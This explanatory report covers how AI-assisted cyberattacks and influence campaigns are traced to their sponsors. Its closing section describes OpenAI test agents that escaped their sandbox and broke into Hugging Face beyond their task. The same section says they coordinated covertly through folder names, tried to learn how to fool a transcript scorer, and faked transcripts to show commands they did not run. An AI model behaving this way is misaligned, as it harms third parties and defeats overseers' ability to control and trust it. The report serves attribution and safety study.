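Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made a similar criticism in comments to CyberScoop. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things" that existing defences could detect. Other specialists questioned how autonomous the attack had been, as reported in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Even if Anthropic overstated Claude's share of the work, it could still be right about who gave the instructions.

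The missing indicators matter more for attribution. They would not have proved Chinese sponsorship on their own, but other analysts could have compared the servers and tools with those of known Chinese groups. Without the indicators, outsiders had to trust Anthropic, much as they had to trust the US government after the Sony attack. A provider may have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting customers' privacy and concealing how it detects misuse. But it also gains attention when people believe its models are powerful enough to run an espionage campaign. Anthropic's attribution may well be correct, but outsiders have little public evidence with which to judge it.

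Anthropic gave a little more detail in September 2026, when it linked a different group, which it called GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 had attacked military intelligence targets in Ukrainian and other European governments. One of its operators was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz", and Anthropic found that this person's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage.

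A name like that gives other investigators something to search for, as "cpyy" did in the Chinese case. Anthropic could also compare its account records with earlier public reports about Midnight Blizzard. "Consistent with" is still cautious, because a criminal contractor or another Russian agency might have similar methods and targets.

### Attackers who run their own models

Attackers can avoid a provider's scrutiny by running an open-weight model themselves, but the Acronis case shows that they may have to settle for a less effective one. The operator first tried commercial models, which helped build the system but repeatedly refused requests to find or exploit weaknesses. Some responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models refused too. The operator ended up using locally run models that somebody had altered to stop them refusing. These were less effective,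 had limited computing power and made many mistakes.

In such a case, the providers may have records of how the operator built the system, even though they have none of the attacks. Those records could still identify a customer. But investigators would first have to know which providers to ask, and a single provider may see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

Even without a provider, AI agents leave a written record. A person working alone can keep a plan in their head, but an agent needs instructions and usually keeps notes or logs. Investigators can sometimes find these on the attacker's server. Acronis obtained an unusually complete view of the twelve agents, including their roles, errors and refusals.

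Unit 42 had similar luck when an attacker's agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which exposed the operation to outsiders. Andy Piazza, who directs the team's threat research, said investigators could read the configuration files and the instructions to the models, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. The attacker had tried to break into more than 400 targets.

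From this material, Unit 42 identified a Chinese-speaking operator who used the names "knaithe" and "KnYuan". The operator sent instructions over the messaging service Telegram to an agent that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent could look for vulnerable machines, find suitable attack tools and begin an attack on its own. The operator carried out other attacks by hand.

DeepSeek both releases open-weight models and runs them for customers. If an attacker uses the hosted service, the company may have useful records, but it is in China, and foreign police would have to get the records from it. A government that sponsored an attack would have little reason to help. Provider records are therefore most useful when the provider is in a country that wants the case solved.

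Investigators can't count on the attacker's agent making a mistake like this. Two exposed servers also don't show how often such mistakes happen, because operations that leave no server open are less likely to become detailed case studies.

Attackers sometimes volunteer information as well. In the intrusion where the attackers took the victim's AI keys, the agent left an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited. During ransom negotiations, the attackers told Unit 42 that they had used leading AI models and specialised attack software, according to OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. Investigators should treat this claim with some caution, since extortionists may exaggerate their abilities to frighten a victim into paying, but a provider could check part of it against its records.

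### Google's fully automated attack

If no person takes part in a break-in, the victim's logs contain no human working hours or typing mistakes to study. Google reported such a case in November 2026. Two months earlier, it had seen AI agents do much of the work under human direction but had not observed a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

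Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that Google named "exploit_agent". The system watched for security updates to widely used software and compared the code before and after each update to find the weakness it had fixed. It then wrote and launched an attack on machines that still had the weakness. It used both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own computers. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran without a person at any stage of the intrusion.

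The researchers found a server that the attackers had used to prepare their operations. Victims' data on the server suggests that the attackers targeted French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors (Lazzaroni, 2026, *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*). One script on the server removed web shells that rival attackers had installed.

Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to put the API keys for "auto-exploitation" there instead of pasting them into a chat. API keys are codes that let a program use an online service, such as a provider's AI model.

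The comments are reasonably good evidence that a Russian speaker prepared the system. The instruction about keys had a practical purpose and was on the attackers' server, where they probably didn't expect an investigator to read it. That makes it more convincing than the Russian name in a document that Guccifer 2.0 deliberately leaked.

Still, someone who speaks no Russian can use a model to write fluent Russian comments. Even if nobody meant to deceive, the attackers could have bought or copied the system from a Russian-speaking developer, in which case the comments would reflect the developer's language rather than their own. Headlines saying that Russian-speaking hackers "ran" the attack therefore slightly overstate the evidence.

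The comments are no real evidence of state involvement. Well over 100 million people speak Russian as their first language, and many of them live outside Russia. French media and education websites might interest a Russian spy agency, but a criminal could also find data there to sell. Removing rivals' web shells doesn't show which kind of attacker it was, since both spies and criminals might want a machine to themselves. Google was right not to name a group or a government.

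The API keys could lead to better evidence than the language of the comment. If investigators recovered a key for a commercial AI service, the provider could look up the account, payments and connections behind it. The attack may have run without a person, but somebody still had to obtain the keys and set up the server.

### Faster investigators and more attacks

AI can help investigators as well as attackers. Models can read large quantities of logs, translate messages and compare a new program with thousands of old ones. They are especially useful for reading an agent's notes, since there may be far too many for a person to read. The operator in the Acronis case had trouble keeping up with the agents' output. Google promotes its Gemini models for defence in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), but it sells such tools and so is not an independent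 judge of how well they work.

More attacks may use up the time that AI saves. Google counted 22 cases in August 2026 in which attackers exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to Otto, the monthly figure was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. Better detection might explain part of the rise, and these figures include attacks that didn't use AI.

Analysts also have more broken attack code to sort through. In October 2026, people published or shared hundreds of supposed attack programs within days of a fix for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. An analyst has to rule out the broken ones before working out who is using the rest.

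Suppose a team can properly investigate 100 attacks a year, and 100 take place. If AI doubles the team's speed but the number of attacks triples, the team can investigate only 200 of the 300, so a third now go uninvestigated. A government could prioritize the most damaging attacks, which would keep q high for a major attack on a power grid but let it fall for routine theft.

An attack's speed may matter less for attribution than for defence. ITPro describes attackers whose AI agents took over a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours. An investigator can still identify the attackers weeks later and help to punish them, but only automated defences or very quick responders are likely to stop them in time.

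## Can AI-run influence operations be traced to their sponsors?

An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to change what a public believes or does. A government might run social media accounts that pose as citizens of another country, or pay a company to run them. Investigators can often trace such a campaign to a country and sometimes to a contractor, but they rarely have public evidence of who ordered it. AI removes some of the clues that used to expose fake accounts, such as clumsy English and repeated slogans. But operators who use a commercial chatbot leave a record of their drafts and plans with its provider.

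### Deciding whether there was an attack

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and breaking into a computer is a crime whoever does it. But arguing about politics is legal in most democracies, even for foreigners. An influence campaign becomes an attack because the people behind it lie about who they are, and readers usually can't tell that from the posts.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who posed as Americans. They blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and posted their comments beside links to genuine news stories. Many real Americans had the same complaint, so anyone who treated it as a sign of Chinese involvement would mostly accuse innocent people. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate, but the company has a stake in it because it depends on new data centres.

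People who share an opinion can also look as if they are working together. Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) explain in *The Bear Necessities*, a Google study of pro-Russian campaigns, that separate groups often take up a topic at the same time because they are reacting to the same news. Some promote the Kremlin's views without instructions. A government can mistake these sympathisers for Russian agents, and can just as easily miss a real operation because a convincing fake account looks like it belongs to an ordinary citizen.

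### Accounts, language and money

Investigators rely on five main kinds of evidence, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Evidence | What it can show | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | One operator controls many accounts | Each account can post different, fluent text |
| Shared infrastructure | Where the operators work, or which campaigns are connected | Fairly little, though a model can write code to manage accounts |
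| Payments | Who employs a contractor or influencer | There may be fewer people to pay |
| Leaked documents | Clients, plans and methods | Fewer employees can leak, and forgery is easier |
| Provider records | Instructions, drafts and plans | This evidence is new, but it exists only if a provider runs the model |

Repeated wording used to expose many campaigns. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, Chinese state-backed accounts posted identical lines and recycled stock photographs, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. But a chatbot can write a different message for every account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how somebody connected with Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. Six appeared on X, each on a different account. Searching X for duplicated text would not have connected the accounts, but OpenAI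 had the originals and could look for exact matches.

Some operators still reuse wording across accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts that sided with the chipmaker Nvidia in arguments about selling AI chips to China. Six of them made the same point about Nvidia's newest chips in nearly the same words.

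Language errors are also becoming rarer, but operators have to catch all of them to stay hidden. The Russian-speaking users in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. They were promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website said it was in Israel. An article on the site, which ChatGPT had not written, called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and a German or English speaker would be very unlikely to use it. In another campaign, somebody tried to hide the use of AI by deleting the long dashes that ChatGPT often uses, which left garbled text on a Ghanaian news site.

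As with malicious code, language is weak evidence of who is responsible. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2025) that a campaign's use of state media's stories, simplified Chinese characters and mainland phrases suggested Beijing's direct involvement. But a patriotic citizen in Shanghai would write in much the same way.

An operation's private prompts to an AI model are a better clue to its sponsor than its public posts. The people posing as Americans in the data centre campaign, for example, wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese.

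An operation's infrastructure can contradict its false identity. Facebook shows where the managers of some pages are, and one page that claimed to be an Argentine news outlet had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. But operators can buy an old account with somebody else's history. A page called Kenya Watchtower, which published content from a Russian operation, was originally called "Farmtown5".

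Payments can establish a link to a sponsor that shared opinions can't. The Council of the EU (2026) cited payments from the Russian state broadcaster RT, averaging about $2,000 a month in the first nine months of 2024, when it put Alexandra Jost on the EU sanctions list. The payments are good evidence of a relationship with the Russian state, but they don't show that RT dictated what she said.

### Watermarks and signed records

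Some AI companies add a watermark to the images and videos their models make. This is a faint pattern that people can't notice but a matching detector can find. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes used Google's watermark, SynthID, to establish that AI had made a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). SynthID can survive compression, resizing and screenshots, but only participating companies add it, including OpenAI, which joined in May 2026.

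To create a signed provenance record, the software that makes or edits a file attaches a note of what it did and a hash of the file, like the codes proposed for nuclear records. It then signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public certificate and recalculate the hash to see whether the file has changed since. The main standard for these records is C2PA.

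People can strip such records from a file, as Redmond Magazine's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI Generated Media* (2026) notes. Microsoft researchers examined this and other attacks in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). They modelled 60 combinations of watermarks, signed records and fingerprints (codes for recognising copies of known files). Only 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those required either a valid signed record that matched the file or a watermark pointing to such a record stored elsewhere.

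Detectors can also be unreliable in practice. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini chatbot about an image that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported finding marks from Google's AI tools, but later answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

Even a perfect watermark would identify only the tool used. In late 2025, videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers spread on TikTok, and the most popular had over 2.1 million views. DW traced many of them to a single account, which had since disappeared. Some still had the visible mark of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and a detection company told Euronews (2025) that others also came from Sora, with the mark removed. None of this revealed who ran the account. It could have been a Russian agency, a Russian sympathiser or a teenager chasing views.

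The Carnegie Endowment found that Iran's supporters shared fake videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv during the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, some with the watermark of Google's Veo generator. The watermark identified the generator, much as an isotopic signature can identify a reactor, but it didn't implicate the United States, because anyone with an internet connection can use Veo.

As with AI-written code, identifying the tool mainly helps investigators choose which provider to ask for records. Signed records could reveal more if they named the file's creator, but that would endanger anonymous journalists and dissidents. Microsoft is working on ways to verify a signed record without revealing the signer.

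### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and posts accusing her of far-right views. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

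The progress report listed hashtags that the campaign had launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X and other sites from late October, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi. The user had outlined the campaign before the posts appeared, which someone who had merely seen the posts could not have done.

OpenAI linked the user to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user's reports described similar work by public security teams in several provinces, with 300 operators in one province. One report mentioned a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal details. In 2024, OpenAI had connected a site with that exact name to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign. In 2023, Meta, Facebook's owner, had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese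 law enforcement.

This is unusually strong evidence that the user was involved, but weaker evidence about who gave the orders, because it is largely one person's account and officials writing progress reports have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the claims.

The discovery also depended on the user's careless choice to tidy up the reports with ChatGPT. The campaign's posts did not appear to come from ChatGPT, and the user described teams that ran Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI would have seen nothing if the user had tidied up the reports with one of those models instead.

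### Contractors and unnamed clients

Many investigations trace an operation only as far as a contractor. OpenAI thought the people behind the data centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, but it named neither the company nor the provinces. For a second group of accounts, which criticised American tariffs, OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation".

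The Burke Institute case has a similar gap. OpenAI said the accounts "very likely originated in Russia", because the users wrote in Russian and hid their location, but it did not name a sponsor. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian users. The people in Israel might have been partners, employees or dupes.

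In an operation aimed at African readers, an OpenAI user who probably worked in Russia pasted in Russian-language edits and feedback that the user attributed to a manager. This shows that somebody supervised the work, but not whether the manager worked for a government, a company or a rich patron. OpenAI had begun investigating after a tip from Meta. Companies can learn more by combining evidence, because social networks can see who runs the fake accounts and model providers can see who writes for them.

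The pro-Nvidia accounts show the danger of inferring a sponsor from who benefits. Model Republic, a publication of the campaign group The Midas Project, traced them to an Israeli influence operation that claimed to have closed. The same accounts supported one side in Sudan's civil war, so they were apparently working for several clients. Some of the posts benefited Nvidia, but they might also have benefited investors or other companies that wanted to sell chips to China. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to identify the source.

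In October 2025 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported on a network that used AI-made videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. It concluded that an Israeli government agency or a contractor was most likely responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*. This difference matters for retaliation because a contractor could have been working for another client.

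Google's regular announcements of deleted accounts are even vaguer. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) describes 28 YouTube channels that supported a Hungarian political party as part of operations "linked to Russia". That link is enough for Google to remove the channels, but a government would need to know much more before imposing sanctions.

### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents can reveal clients that investigators could not identify from the posts alone. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. An employee angry about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson, who reads Mandarin, was sceptical at first but came to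 believe the documents were important.

The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which would follow political debates, profile individual users and write messages to suit them. GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. It also said it had identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts during an effort to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law, and had recommended messages to influence Taiwan's 2024 election.

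*Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that a list of GoLaxy's active clients includes China's internet regulator, the government office responsible for Taiwan policy and a military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. Other pages of the leaked documents mention work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. Former American officials told The New York Times that US intelligence had information confirming the company's partnerships with Chinese intelligence. After the newspaper contacted GoLaxy, the company began deleting references to its government work from its website.

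GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". Its claim of independence is hard to accept in full, since a state research academy founded it and a state-controlled company invested in it. But Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controlled GoLaxy. American officials believed that Beijing endorsed the company's influence work, even if it didn't manage the company day to day.

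A company's sales material is poor evidence of what its product can do. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes GoLaxy only as a firm that "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military. The documents don't establish whether GoLaxy's product, GoPro, ever wrote and distributed propaganda automatically, and former officials said they had seen no GoLaxy campaign in the United States. But the Taiwanese official quoted by the Taipei Times said that GoLaxy's methods had already produced disinformation and deepfakes during the 2024 election.

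The client list supports the claim that GoLaxy worked for the Chinese state. To blame the state for a particular campaign, investigators would also need evidence that one of those clients ordered it. AI may make such leaks rarer, because a campaign that needs ten employees instead of several hundred has fewer people who might develop a grievance against their employer.

### How far opinion moves

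Most of these campaigns reached very few people. OpenAI found no video with more than four views on one YouTube channel attacking Takaichi. The ChatGPT user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. In the Rybar case, the most popular of the six tweets had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. The same prompt produced both tweets, so the difference probably came from the accounts' follower numbers.

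AI can be very persuasive when people pay attention to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models changed more minds than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in such experiments have agreed to a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

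Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

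| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive scale combining three questions showed a small effect, but the effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large on that scale.

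One reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The mentions were also short. People whose earlier conversations suggested the chatbot would have more chances to raise the subject heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

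The experiment is most relevant to a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. A foreign government with fake accounts has less access to its audience, but it can post about politics all day without waiting for a chance to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so they would expect smaller effects in a heated election.

Still, a small effect could decide a very close referendum. Suppose ten million people vote, and two million of them use a chatbot with a hidden bias towards "yes". If one in a hundred of those users switches from "no" to "yes", 20,000 votes move and the gap between the two sides changes by 40,000, or 0.4% of all votes.

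Nobody could prove afterwards that a campaign had caused a 1-point shift. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so an experiment like this one would need about 19,000 people to distinguish a shift that small from no shift at the usual statistical standard. A government investigating a real campaign also has no randomly chosen group of voters who did not see the propaganda.

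### Sanctions, charges and proportion

A government that can't measure the harm can still punish the attempt, just as courts punish attempted robbery. The EU's case against Jost relied on her funding and activities, and did not require proof that she had changed anyone's mind. But severe retaliation for a campaign that may have persuaded nobody would look disproportionate, and voters and allies would be right to object.

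Punishment is easier to justify when a campaign has identifiable victims. The ChatGPT user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and others who spread a fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents, allegedly by using fake accounts and disrupting online meetings. The charges evidently didn't end such work, since the ChatGPT user described very similar methods more than two years later.

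The main response in Europe has been sanctions, which freeze assets and ban EU citizens and companies from providing money to those listed. The EU created its sanctions programme for Russian "hybrid" activities in October 2024 with the stated aim of deterrence, according to Euromaidan Press' *EU's hybrid threats sanctions list grows to 88 names*. The list, which isn't limited to influence operations, covered 47 people and 15 organisations in July 2025. By April 2026 it covered 69 people and 19 organisations, according to Brice (2026) in *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities it says are linked to disinformation*.

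Some of the EU's reasons for imposing sanctions are stronger than others. It said that Nathalie Yamb, a social media personality, had adopted Moscow's language about the West and had links to an organisation connected with Russian private military companies (Cyprus Mail's *EU sanctions nine Russians and six entities for hybrid threats* (2025)). The links are relevant evidence, but a sincere critic of the West might also repeat Moscow's language. If governments punish people for their opinions, people have less reason to stay out of covert campaigns, and the threat of punishment deters less.

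The United States has occasionally named a sponsor at the top of a foreign government. When it imposed sanctions over Doppelganger, a campaign that imitated real news websites, it identified several Russian contractors and said the Russian Presidential Administration was behind them. In 2024 it also accused RT of running covert operations, some of them for Russian intelligence.

Doppelganger replaced its blocked web addresses and carried on. Sadowski and Wahlstrom found that other operators kept using accounts after researchers had exposed them, and sometimes mocked the researchers. This suggests that the penalties are too weak to stop established operators. It doesn't prove that sanctions deter nobody, because campaigns that never started can't be observed. Sanctions have had some effect as denial, by helping to limit how much Russian state media can produce and distribute.

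Sanctions are more likely to deter the people who carry out campaigns than the governments that order them. A Rybar user drafted plans for political interference in Africa with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Suppose a government thinks a year of such a campaign is worth $1 million, so it expects to gain $400,000 after paying the full budget. If it sees a 20% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to deter it. That amount is trivial for a state but serious for a small contractor, provided the contractor has money or customers abroad.

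The sponsor may also expect to gain much more than it does. GoLaxy told its clients that its system had "already produced certain political effects". Officials who read only reports like that may keep paying for campaigns that hardly anyone sees.

Punishment also requires someone to investigate. The New York Times reported that by August 2025 the Trump administration had dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency that warned the public about foreign influence operations. American spy agencies still collected information about these operations.

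## How was the Hugging Face break-in traced to OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and it was more than a week before anyone there knew they had done it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, ended it and reconstructed thousands of the intruder's steps, but did not publicly name a culprit. The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, eleven days after it began, by comparing their findings.

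The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They escaped their isolated test environment through a server that supplied software packages, collected Hugging Face passwords and access codes left exposed online, and uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's computers reveal secrets and run commands.

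### From the break-in to the admission

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. Several of its security systems had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company had reported the attack to the police but did not know which AI model the attacker had used.

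OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) date this contact to 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists it under 16 July.

On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own research systems. Agents had broken into these too, in a separate episode that OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Investigators traced the activity to an account at an outside storage service, where they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been keeping.

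OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

The two credentials would have been fairly weak evidence on their own. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could also have found them, and OpenAI wrote only that the overlap made a connection "possible". The storage account is better evidence, though its password had also been public. But an unrelated attacker is very unlikely to have used the same credentials and storage account and also left traces of OpenAI's server. OpenAI's admission is more convincing because the company had every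 reason to look for another explanation.

Eleven days is quick for tracing a cyberattack, but OpenAI, whose agents broke in, did much of the tracing. It might also have taken longer if the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI itself, because that attack set off the alert.

### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, too many for people to read quickly. It gave the records to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days.

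Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading models hosted by their providers. The models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

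The model's help mattered because the intruder had scrambled much of its traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they contained, according to noze. The investigators recovered the rest after working out the key.

While ending the attack, Hugging Face also retrieved agent logs from a machine the agents had used to launch it, according to the company's account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had taken over the machine, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting.

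These sources answered some of the basic questions of attribution much better than others:

| Question | What Hugging Face had | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? | Its own alerts and logs | Little, since OpenAI had not noticed the break-in |
| What did the attacker use? | The method of entry and signs of an autonomous agent system | The models: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
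| Who operated it? | The name of an OpenAI server and a storage account | Proof that the agents came from OpenAI's own test |
| Did anyone order it? | A list of the files the intruder had opened | The agents' instructions, messages and reasoning |

The files the intruder opened suggested a motive. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told The Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed to contain problems and solutions from ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. A thief would have little use for these, but an AI system taking the test might. This suggested that the intruder came from somebody testing AI agents, which many companies and universities do.

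### Could Hugging Face have named OpenAI unaided?

Hugging Face had the server's name by 20 July, when it told OpenAI, and may have had it a week earlier. If the name was in the logs from the launchpad, Hugging Face received it around 13 July, but somebody still had to find it among thousands of scrambled entries and recognise what it meant. The public statement of 16 July did not mention OpenAI.

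Hugging Face probably had an earlier clue. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face kept records of those connections, the records would have led to OpenAI's address.

These clues suggest that Hugging Face could have come to suspect OpenAI within days, without help. Accusing the company would have been rash, because the same evidence would fit an OpenAI customer misusing its service, or a hacker who had broken into OpenAI and was using its server as a relay. OpenAI's address would also appear in Hugging Face's records for innocent reasons, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer.

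In its first statement, Hugging Face considered whether the attacker had used a hosted model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. Most of the agents were actually using an unreleased OpenAI model, in a test that had got out of control. Elimination had the same weakness here as with Libya's uranium, because few investigators in early July would have considered an accidental attack by a leading AI company as a possibility.

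Hugging Face could have checked its suspicion by asking OpenAI. OpenAI called on 17 July to ask about its own data, and if Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, sharing what each company knew might have settled the question three days sooner.

### What 1,300 transcripts showed about motive

Investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn why the agents attacked. The transcripts record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. In late July, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when Constantin (2026) reported the demands in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

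OpenAI opened its records to outside researchers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a "message board" that the agents had improvised by creating folders on the package server and writing messages in the folder names. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

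Hugging Face had concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a secret code, called a flag, from the program it was attacking. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs, which might show how to fool that scorer.

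The agents broke into another company to look for clues about a check that OpenAI was not running. An agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better, because many of the agents had tasks they were confident were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. OpenAI's figures also fit this explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But each explanation could be true of different agents.

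The transcripts are also the best evidence that no person ordered the attack. The agents had instructions to use one specific flaw in each target, with a warning that other methods would fail. The orders to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. One, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and then helped coordinate the others by assigning them different parts of the work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

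An investigator who traced the orders back would go from one agent to another and finally reach a person who had started a test. OpenAI operated the agents, but nobody sponsored the attack.

### How far to trust the developer's records

OpenAI's records also had weaknesses, because the agents had tried to falsify them. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

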